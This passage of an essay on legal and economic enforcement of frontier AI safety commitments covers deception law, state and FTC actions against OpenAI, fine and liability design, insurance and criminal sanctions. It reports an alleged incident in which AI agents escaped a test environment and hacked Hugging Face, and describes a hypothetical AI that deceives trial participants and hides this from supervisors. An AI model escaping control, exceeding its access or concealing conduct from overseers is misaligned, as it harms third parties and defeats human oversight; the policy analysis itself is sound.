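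The same would apply to the developer in the example if it had announced in May that it was dropping the test. A customer who bought access in June would have little basis for claiming to have been misled. But people who had already paid or invested because of the January promise could still have a claim. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. The FTC treated applying the new policy to old data as unfair. A customer on an annual contract might make a similar argument about a safety test, though the developer could answer that it had never promised that customer anything about future models.

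The company could also deceive people by the way it makes the change, for example by silently deleting the promise or by announcing a "strengthened" policy without mentioning that it had dropped the test. Investors might argue that the company had to correct what it told them earlier, but American courts disagree about how far a company must update a statement that was true when made.

Like SB 53, laws against deception let a developer drop a test and avoid most liability, as long as it is open about the change.

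### What the authorities have done

American officials have begun to use these general laws against AI developers, mainly OpenAI. Much of this activity followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. As of December 2026, the known steps are demands for information, investigations and lawsuits, and none is known to have led to a finding that a developer committed fraud or deception.

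Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August. They told the company to keep all material relating to the hack and said it "may have violated" state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) reports that they also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it could run them responsibly. The attorneys general can't halt a company's research with a letter, but OpenAI would take a serious legal risk by destroying records after receiving one.

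Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued OpenAI a subpoena (a legally enforceable demand for evidence) on 24 August. Its attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The subpoena covers safety protocols, records of the models' behaviour and the damage from the hack, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that the dispute over what OpenAI had to hand over was still unresolved on 18 September.

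The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The advocacy group EPIC had asked for something similar two years earlier in *In re OpenAI* (2024). When it confirmed the inquiry, the FTC didn't say whether it had found a violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

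In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. With these, the FTC could compare what each company told the public with what it did. The inquiry also creates a criminal risk, because a company that lies in its answers may violate section 1001 or obstruct the investigation. Uber's former security chief was convicted in 2022 after concealing a data breach from the FTC.

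Several states have gone beyond investigating OpenAI and sued it. On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate lawsuits accusing the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Oregon sued on 17 November and asked for at least $2.035 billion in damages. Its attorney general said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the case, KLCC reported. The state alleges that OpenAI's violations were "willful", which under Oregon's consumer law requires only that the company should have known it was breaking the law. Criminal law usually sets a higher bar for willfulness.

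These cases mostly concern how ChatGPT treats teenagers and other vulnerable users. The link between a safety claim and a customer's decision is fairly easy to see here. A parent may well let a child use a chatbot because the company says it is safe.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to frontier safety commitments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But the state says the company broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

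If the evidence supports these allegations, California has a stronger deception claim than it would over a broken promise, because an assurance about constant oversight describes what the company is doing now. The state may have more trouble showing that such assurances were likely to mislead ordinary users about anything they cared about. But the complaint's caption also cites public nuisance, alongside the Unfair Competition Law (it doesn't cite SB 53). A nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so the state could win it without proving that OpenAI misled anyone.

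OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. Those reports may help to show good faith now, but they can't settle whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate.

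Florida has opened the only confirmed criminal investigation of a developer under general law. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it on 21 April 2026, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026). The investigation concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Investigators say ChatGPT answered the suspect's questions about weapons, ammunition, and the best time and place to attack. Uthmeier's office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats from users and on reporting crimes. OpenAI has denied that its products were connected to the allegations.

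Florida is investigating whether a company can be criminally responsible for help that its product gave to a killer, not whether the company broke a safety commitment. Uthmeier called this "uncharted territory". Just Security explains that to convict someone of aiding a crime, prosecutors typically have to prove that the defendant acted with the purpose of making the crime succeed. That would be very hard to prove against a developer whose chatbot answered a stranger's questions. In mid-October, Free Press Journal still described the case as an investigation and reported no charges.

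In a separate civil lawsuit filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Florida alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In late September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary order to stop OpenAI developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order could cost a company of OpenAI's size far more than any penalty available under the state's consumer law.

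## How large must a fine or a damages award be to deter?

A fine deters a company if the company loses more, on average, by breaking the rule than it gains. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. Economists still start from this reasoning, which implies that the decision depends on the chance of punishment as well as its size.

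Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, express this with three quantities:

- **g** is what the company gains from the breach.
- **p** is the probability that it has to pay, meaning that the state both discovers the breach and wins the case.
- **F** is the fine.

The company gains g and pays F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by g − (p × F). The breach stops paying once p × F, the expected sanction, is at least as large as g. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest fine that deters:

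F ≥ g ÷ p

A fine equal to the developer's gain from a breach is enough if the state penalises every breach. If it penalises only one in ten, the fine has to be ten times the gain.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion has promised to finish a biological-weapons test before releasing a model, and the test needs another 21 days. Suppose also that releasing the model now would earn the company an extra $50 million, with a 20% chance of having to pay a fine. The gain is fairly modest for a company that takes in about $55 million on an average day.

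The fine needed is $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million. The table compares that with the expected cost of three penalties: the $1 million maximum for a first violation in the American state laws; $1 million for each of the 21 days, which might be possible if a court counted every day as a separate violation; and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, or $600 million for this developer.

| Chance of paying (p) | Fine needed | Expected cost: $1 million once | Expected cost: $1 million a day for 21 days | Expected cost: 3% of turnover |
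|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $0.05 million | $1.05 million | $30 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $0.1 million | $2.1 million | $60 million |
| **20%** | **$250 million** | **$0.2 million** | **$4.2 million** | **$120 million** |
| 50% | $100 million | $0.5 million | $10.5 million | $300 million |
| 100% | $50 million | $1 million | $21 million | $600 million |

Neither of the smaller penalties would deter this developer, even if it were certain to pay. The 3% fine would deter it if the chance of being penalised were 20%, but not if it were 5%. The threshold is about 8%, or one breach in twelve, so even a regulator that can impose large fines must catch and penalise a fair number of offenders.

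These are also legal maximums, and the developer will care about the fine it expects. If it has a 20% chance of paying, the European Commission would have to impose at least $250 million, or 1.25% of turnover, to deter it. If the developer expected a fine of $100 million, the expected cost would be only $20 million and the early release would be profitable.

The result is just as sensitive to the gain. If a three-week lead over a rival were worth $500 million, the fine would have to be $2.5 billion, more than four times the EU maximum for this company. The calculation also leaves out other deterrents, such as legal fees, bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws, which reduce the fine needed. Delay increases it, because a fine paid after years of litigation deters less than one due immediately.

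Doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected fine, p × F, as much as doubling the fine itself. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in the simplest case, the cheapest policy is to fine a few offenders as much as they can pay, because investigators cost money and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. They also give reasons to set fines lower. Juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is severe, and offenders may work harder to avoid detection, so the chance of a fine can fall as its size rises.

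### Should the fine match the gain or the harm?

The $250 million figure depends only on the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell's own formula for the best fine, F = h ÷ p, instead uses h, the harm to other people. Under that rule, a company commits a breach only if it gains more than everyone else loses, which economists generally regard as the right result.

Where harm is only a possibility, h is the average or expected harm. Suppose the early release adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so the fine should be $500 million, twice what it takes to deter this developer. If the chance were one in 10,000, the fine should be $50 million. The developer would then release the model early, because its gain exceeds the expected sanction of $10 million. Under this theory, early release would be the right decision, because the gain also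 exceeds the expected harm.

That conclusion is hard to apply to a safety test, because the developer runs the test to find out how large the risk is. If it skips the test, nobody knows h. Part of the $50 million may also be sales taken from a rival, which do society little good. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers wouldn't count an offender's gains as a benefit, in which case the law should aim for stronger and possibly complete deterrence. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) treats the harm-based fine and "enough punishment to deter" as special cases of a broader rule that takes account of the cost of preventing one more offence.

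*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives a practical reason to base penalties on harm rather than the offender's gain. If an offender gains $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, a penalty equal to the estimate leaves a $50 profit, however much damage the offence does. If the penalty is instead based on a harm of $20,000, a $50 error in the estimate makes no difference to the offender's decision. In the paper's simulation, gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100, and measurement errors of up to $1 reduced social welfare by 32% when the penalty was based on gain, but by less than 1% when it was based on harm.

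This problem is serious because a developer knows its gain much better than a regulator does and has every reason to understate it. But estimates of catastrophic AI risk could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, far more than the errors in the simulation. It is probably sensible to treat a generous estimate of g ÷ p as the minimum and go higher where there is good evidence of serious danger.

A fine set as a percentage of turnover isn't tied to the gain from the breach or the harm it caused, but it doesn't become trivial as a company grows. California's failed SB 1047 based its civil penalties on the cost of training the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil criticised this in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) because a model that is expensive to train isn't necessarily more dangerous. The same criticism applies to turnover.

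### What a claimant must prove

Courts base damages on the harm done, so no regulator has to estimate it in advance. But the developer pays only if the harm happens and someone sues and wins. Suppose a terrorist group uses the untested model during the 21 days to help make a biological weapon, and the victims' families sue the developer for negligence. They generally have to prove both that the developer failed to take reasonable care (breach) and that this failure led to the deaths in a reasonably foreseeable way (causation).

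The broken promise helps plaintiffs prove breach. They would have a much weaker case against a developer that had done everything its competitors do. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask narrow questions about carelessness. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A developer that ran all the standard tests would therefore probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

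Following industry custom isn't a complete defence, as the 1932 tugboat case showed, but the families would have to identify a better precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult when researchers are still working out what good precautions look like. Much of the evidence is also inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" for this reason. That is an overstatement, because American courts can make a defendant hand over documents before trial, but the families would still need money and expert help to understand them.

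Causation may be even harder to prove. If the developer finished the test after 21 days and found nothing alarming, skipping it made no difference. If the test did reveal a danger, the families would have to show that the developer would have acted on it and stopped the attack, and the developer could argue that the terrorists would simply have used another model. It could also argue that the terrorists, rather than the company, were legally responsible. Courts tend to accept that argument when the misuse was unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to claim they could not foresee it.

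Negligence liability can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers, because a record of known risks may later help a claimant. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and is particularly concerned because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

### What strict liability changes

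Under strict liability, the families would still have to prove causation but not breach. The developer would therefore gain by inventing safeguards better than the industry standard, whereas negligence law gives it little reason to do more than reasonable care requires.

Weil argues that frontier models already meet the test for abnormally dangerous activities in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is clearly uncommon, but whether it is dangerous enough is more debatable.

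Legislators could settle the question. The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026 that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, took a different approach, which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes as similar to strict liability. It would let people who weren't using the model sue the developer if the model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a human did it. A court wouldn't need to ask whether the developer had been careful.

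The main objection is that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Weil answers that a developer would hold back only when the expected harm approached the expected benefit, which is when society should want it to. This answer assumes that the developer receives most of the benefit. If a model produced $10 billion of value for the public but only $1 billion for its developer, an expected liability of $2 billion could stop a release that was good for society. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes, which are sensible, but legislators would have to provide them alongside the new liability.

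Others want less liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes encouraging developers to join a private oversight scheme by protecting those that do from tort claims over users' misuse. One version would remove the protection for the largest harms, such as property damage above $500 million. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would have protected developers only if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports and was careless but not reckless could therefore have avoided paying for the worst accidents.

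### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If a disaster costs $100 billion and the developer has $20 billion in assets and no insurance, the victims can recover at most $20 billion and must bear the rest.

The limit on what the developer can lose distorts its incentives long before any disaster. In the running example, early release adds a one-in-1,000 chance of the $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. Waiting for the test costs the developer only $50 million, so society is better off if it waits. But the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so early release adds only $20 million to its expected damages and leaves it $30 million ahead. If the victims had only an even chance of winning their case, those expected damages would fall to $10 million.

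A judgment-proof company also has little financial reason to limit the damage. A safeguard that cut the cost of the disaster from $100 billion to $30 billion would save the victims $70 billion but save the developer nothing. Fines, too, can't take more than an offender has, which is one reason Polinsky and Shavell consider adding imprisonment when an offender can't pay enough. A developer's market value is a poor guide to what it could pay, because much of that value might disappear after a disaster.

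### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when their systems cause smaller harms. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

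The system's deceit suggests that it could have done something much worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would therefore add $20 million in punitive damages to each participant's $100,000. The companies responsible would then pay for the catastrophic risk while they could still afford to.

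The calculation, like some calculations of fines, leaves out the chance that the developer will escape paying. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion rather than $2 billion to make developers bear the full risk. Whether punitive damages could be large enough depends on how many near misses there are for every catastrophe, which nobody knows. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they probably wouldn't be enough.

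American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The award in Weil's example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would satisfy the Constitution. Weil cites some support in precedent for high multiples and thinks state courts or legislatures could adopt his approach. A statute would give developers fair warning, though it couldn't override a constitutional limit.

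Critics doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of risk, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That's true, but a regulator can require a test without estimating the risk exactly, while a jury would have to choose a specific probability to set damages. For a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion in harm, choosing 0.2% instead of 0.02% would raise the award by $1.8 billion.

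Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. To address this, Weil proposes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the size of an award should depend heavily on how closely the accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a developer would save the most by fixing faults that could also cause a catastrophe.

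The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be a real example. In a forum discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one commenter thought Hugging Face hadn't suffered enough harm to sue OpenAI, while another thought it could claim its cleanup costs. Either way, ordinary damages would probably be small for such an alarming event. Weil's approach would let a jury consider how much worse the attack could have been, but only if Hugging Face chose to sue.

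### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before deploying a potentially dangerous model, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. In the running example, $30 billion of insurance would increase the money available to victims from $20 billion to $50 billion. Releasing early would then add $50 million to expected payouts, equal to the developer's gain from it. With any more cover, waiting would be cheaper, provided the insurer knew about the unfinished test and charged for the extra risk.

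A developer must also pay a premium immediately, while a lawsuit is a distant possibility. The timing matters because a developer that underestimates its risks will also underestimate its future damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models may be those that wrongly believe their models are safest. An insurer could refuse to cover these companies or charge more than they could afford.

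A company with insurance has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, set safety conditions and leave it to pay part of any loss. But some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks. A developer couldn't meet the insurance requirement just by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

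Insurers usually want a limit on what they might have to pay, and they have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would follow the nuclear industry by requiring developers to carry insurance and making them strictly liable up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. Weil opposes a cap because developers would no longer bear the cost of the worst outcomes. His objection is right in principle, but a developer with $20 billion in assets wouldn't bear those costs without a cap either. A high cap backed by insurance could deter that developer more than unlimited liability it can't pay.

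### Can a small fine make things worse?

A fine that is too small to deter may do harm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

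Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their previous level. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the parents didn't become punctual again.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and then concluded from the small fine that the consequences weren't serious.

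The explanation based on guilt applies less well to companies, which routinely weigh legal costs against profits, but guilt may still matter inside an AI developer. An engineer who objects to skipping a promised test has a stronger argument if colleagues see the promise as an obligation than if the finance department has budgeted $1 million for breaking it. The other explanation applies more directly, because before SB 53 a developer couldn't know how California would respond if it broke its framework. Now it knows that the maximum penalty under that law is $1 million per violation, although it could still face claims under other laws.

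The day-care fine was a private charge with little stigma, whereas a court judgment that a developer broke a safety law could drive away customers and prompt further investigations. The study also covered only a few months at ten day-care centres, so it can't show that a $1 million penalty would make AI developers less careful than no penalty at all. Nor does it suggest that a large fine would backfire, since the parents were paying less than $3.

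A regulator can also keep a company from treating a fine as a fee for a breach by taking away what the company gains from it. If the regulator ordered the developer in the example to withdraw the model on the second day and wait for the test, the developer would lose most of the $50 million gain. But the regulator would have to discover the breach and act within the 21 days.

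## What can criminal punishment do that money cannot?

A criminal court can send people to prison, condemn what a company did, and place the company under supervision. Supporters of criminal liability for AI developers cite all three powers. Critics generally accept prison for individuals who do serious wrong on purpose, but doubt that convicting a company achieves anything that a civil penalty of the same size wouldn't.

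### When fines run out

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in assets could gain $3 billion, rather than $50 million, by releasing a much more capable model before its rivals. If it had a 10% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be at least $30 billion to deter it, which is more than the company owns. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) calls this the "deterrence trap".

Imprisonment can deter an executive when fines cannot, because they can lose their liberty however little money they or the company have. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that nonmonetary sanctions become useful when the fine needed to deter someone exceeds what that person owns. The fine is more likely to exceed it when the offender expects a large gain or has a good chance of escaping punishment.

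Prison is expensive for society, which must run the prisons and loses the prisoner's work. Shavell therefore favours using fines as far as possible before prison, since a larger fine and a shorter sentence can deter the same people at a lower cost. Shavell (1987) adds in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that courts should seldom have to carry out the threat of prison. If courts had perfect information, they would never need to, because everyone the threat could deter would obey the law.

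This theory supports prison for extreme cases, but it also suggests that larger fines are a cheaper option. American legislators could multiply the state laws' maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million by a thousand before reaching the limit of what the largest developers can pay.

Executives also have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas a company can often pay their legal bills, and it or an insurer may cover some personal penalties. Khanna (2022), in *What Rises from the Ashes?*, suggests making it harder for executives to get insurance or reimbursement for certain kinds of wrongdoing. That would make personal fines more effective without sending anyone to prison, though a billionaire founder might still be able to afford them.

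### Does a conviction carry extra shame?

A company may treat a civil penalty as the price of an early release, as the parents in Haifa seem to have treated the day-care fine. A conviction is supposed to make clear that the conduct was wrong and that nobody can buy permission for it. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages only move money between two parties without condemning the conduct. He notes that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. That was a sensible choice for a smaller company, but it meant Hugging Face wouldn't ask a court whether OpenAI had taken proper care.

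There is little evidence that companies suffer more from a criminal label than from a civil one. According to Khanna, studies of share prices don't show large differences between the two, and investors seem to react to how serious the wrongdoing was. His example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for which people tend to remember the $5 billion that a jury awarded in punitive damages (later reduced by the courts) rather than the $125 million criminal settlement. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, adds that companies can avoid the publicity of a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company meets agreed conditions.

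A criminal conviction might hurt AI developers more than most companies, because they compete for a small number of researchers who could easily work elsewhere. Some of those researchers might leave a convicted company. Khanna finds little evidence for this effect in general, and objects that it would harm employees who did nothing wrong.

Individuals probably have more to fear from criminal punishment than companies do. In 1981 Coffee cited research suggesting that stigma was the main deterrent for middle-class offenders, although the researchers had studied people who avoided military service, not executives.

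### Supervision and exclusion

A court can also place a convicted company on probation, for up to five years in the US federal system, and order it to change how it works. A judge could require the developer in the example to rebuild its testing programme and let an outside monitor check every release. This would do more for safety than a payment that left the old programme in place.

However, civil authorities such as the FTC and the European Commission can already do much the same through their orders. US agencies can exclude a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, after either a conviction or a civil judgment for fraud. Khanna points out that legislators could attach the loss of a licence to a civil finding as easily as to a conviction.

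In the forum discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one commenter proposed a closer equivalent to prison. If a model committed a serious offence, nobody could legally run it during its sentence, and the developer would have to show that it had made the model safer before using it again. The lost sales could easily exceed any likely fine. Another commenter objected that a business might suddenly lose a model it depended on because of someone else's strange prompt. A civil regulator could impose the same ban, so the proposal is an argument for stronger powers over models rather than for criminal law.

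### Is convicting a company just an expensive fine?

Since a court can't jail a company, some economists and lawyers see little purpose in prosecuting one. Fischel and Sykes (1996), in *Corporate Crime*, argue that a legal system with proper civil remedies doesn't need corporate criminal liability, and that such liability deters companies too much in practice. Khanna reached a similar conclusion in the same year and restated it in 2022.

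Khanna's argument is partly historical. In the 1600s, English courts began holding towns criminally liable for failing to maintain roads and bridges, because public authorities had few civil powers to enforce those duties. Regulators now have such powers, and they can often gather evidence more easily than prosecutors because criminal defendants have more constitutional protection.

Punishment is also less likely in a criminal case than in a civil one. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of winning a civil case over the skipped test, while a prosecutor with the same evidence has a 30% chance. The criminal fine would have to be twice as large to have the same deterrent effect. The prosecutor might not seek a fine at all. Coffee cites a study of 255 corporate criminal cases from 2001 to 2012 in which nearly half of the companies paid no criminal fine, apparently because prosecutors were satisfied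 with what regulators had collected.

Coffee still defends corporate prosecution because he thinks it gives a company a stronger reason to monitor its employees and identify those responsible, if courts are lenient only with companies that actually do these things. In his earlier article, he also noted that prosecutors can use the same evidence against the company and its executives, often in one trial, and that each defendant has a reason to testify against the others for a lighter sentence.

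Khanna answers that a large civil penalty, with a discount for companies that cooperate, creates the same incentive. I think he is right about the incentive, as long as legislators make the penalty large enough. The remaining reason to use criminal law is public blame, which Khanna accepts as a possible exception.

### Who bears a large penalty?

Coffee lists four groups who may suffer from a company's fine even though they did nothing wrong: shareholders, lenders, workers who lose their jobs, and customers who pay higher prices. A fine for a safety breach might also lead an AI developer short of cash to cut its safety research.

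Judges know this and may impose smaller fines. In the American electrical equipment price-fixing case of the 1950s, General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, which was about 0.1% of its profit.

Coffee's solution is to take the fine in shares. Suppose a court imposed a $5 billion fine on a developer worth $100 billion. Instead of paying cash, the company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, which would end up with about 5% of the company. Existing shareholders and executives with stock options would lose value, but the company would keep its cash and have less reason to dismiss anyone. Coffee says the same approach could work in civil cases.

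The harm to bystanders is an objection to any large cash penalty, civil or criminal. It also strengthens the case for punishing the individuals who made the decision.

### The company, the executive and the engineer

A fine can give a company good reason to obey the law while hardly affecting the executive who decides whether it does. In the original example, a 20% chance of paying the EU's maximum fine of $600 million was enough to make a company that cared only about profit give up the $50 million gain from an early release.

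Now suppose the chief executive owns 0.1% of the company and will receive a $10 million bonus if the model comes out before a rival's. Releasing early brings the executive the bonus and a $50,000 share of the company's gain. The executive's share of the fine would be $600,000, or $120,000 on average given the chance of being fined. Releasing early therefore loses the company money on average but leaves the executive almost $10 million better off.

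Economists of the Chicago school reply that a company facing a large enough fine will solve this problem itself, by changing the bonus or dismissing the executive. It can act on suspicion, without the proof the state needs. This is a reasonable answer if the board is independent, but at a company dominated by its founder, the person who should impose discipline may be the one who made the decision. A founder with a large shareholding would at least bear more of the fine.

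Legislators could instead require a clawback, which makes an executive return pay after a breach, or ban the executive from similar jobs, and neither sanction requires a crime. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must already recover executive bonuses based on incorrect accounts, and a civil court can bar people who commit securities fraud from running listed companies. The table assumes that the executive faces these sanctions whenever the company pays the fine, and that a five-year ban costs the executive $10 million a year in lost pay.

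| Sanctions | Executive's loss if the company pays | Executive's average result from releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| Company fine only | $0.6 million | Gains $9.93 million |
| Company fine and clawback of the bonus | $10.6 million | Gains $7.93 million |
| Company fine, clawback and five-year ban | $60.6 million | Loses $2.07 million |

Taking back the bonus isn't enough on its own, because the executive still keeps it four times out of five. Adding the ban changes the decision, and so would making the executive give up $50 million in shares the company had promised but not yet handed over.

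Coffee proposes that after a conviction, a court stop incentive pay for all senior managers while the company is on probation. Nobody would have to prove which of them knew about the offence. Some blameless managers would lose their bonuses, but Coffee argues that bonuses reward high performance, which a convicted company hasn't shown. Legislators could let a serious civil violation trigger the same rule.

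A ban also removes a dangerous decision-maker from the job, even if it doesn't deter anyone. Existing bans from running listed companies wouldn't stop someone from running a private AI developer, so legislators would need to write a new ban covering anyone in charge of frontier models.

Prison might deter an executive who is too rich to care about lost pay, or who believes that being first matters more than money. The deterrent effect still depends on the chance of conviction. If the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt cut that chance from 20% to 2%, prison would have to seem as bad as losing about $500 million to outweigh the bonus. Many people would consider several years in prison that bad, but perhaps not a few weeks.

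An engineer whose boss tells them to record an unfinished test as complete may gain nothing by agreeing, but could lose their job by refusing. Coffee illustrates this pressure with a manager who considers a conviction three times as bad as dismissal. If breaking the law carries a 25% chance of conviction and obeying it carries a 75% chance of dismissal, the two risks are equally bad for the manager. A slightly higher chance of dismissal would make breaking the law the safer choice.

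The threat of prosecution could help the engineer, because "I could go to prison for this" is a hard objection for a boss to dismiss. Protecting employees from being fired for refusing would address the problem more directly.

Coffee thought that corporate crime was usually committed by lower and middle managers trying to meet targets set by their superiors. Frontier AI may be a partial exception, since major releases are rare and important enough for senior executives to approve them. Prosecutors may therefore find it easier to connect a chief executive to a skipped test than to a factory manager's illegal dumping.

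### The risks of threatening individuals

An executive who could go to prison for a bad release, but receives only a small part of the public benefit from a good one, may become too cautious. If a new model can find security flaws in hospital software, for example, each month of unnecessary delay leaves hospitals exposed to attack. Supporters of criminal liability can answer by limiting the offence to knowing or reckless breaches. An executive who finishes a promised test to avoid prosecution is not being too cautious. The objection is stronger when an executive must judge whether a safeguard is good enough and competent people disagree.

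Criminal liability could also drive away the people a developer needs most. If the head of safety testing had to approve each release, they would gain little from a successful launch and might face charges after a bad one. A careful candidate could turn the job down, leaving it to someone less worried about the law. Legislators could reduce this risk by holding the executive who authorises the release responsible and asking safety staff to certify only facts, such as which tests they ran and what they found, rather than the kind of predictions California's abandoned perjury provision covered.

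There is also a danger that junior staff will take the blame. Coffee warned that if prosecutors pursued only individuals, large companies would sacrifice middle managers and replace them, while senior managers expressed shock and kept demanding the same results. Prosecuting the company can also harm employees. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking Vicarious Criminal Liability*, most companies under investigation stop paying their employees' legal fees and fire anyone who refuses to cooperate fully with the government.

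Coffee would pursue both the company and the individuals. Legislators could also define the offence by who had the authority to stop the release, so that prosecutors would have to look for that person. American courts already do something similar in a few industries under the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

### Which breaches should be crimes?

Even supporters of criminal liability would leave some failures to civil law. Slabe would let regulators penalise a company for missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit, whatever its state of mind. He would allow a criminal conviction only if the company's AI system caused serious harm and the company couldn't prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

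Other proposals put more emphasis on individuals or on disobedience:

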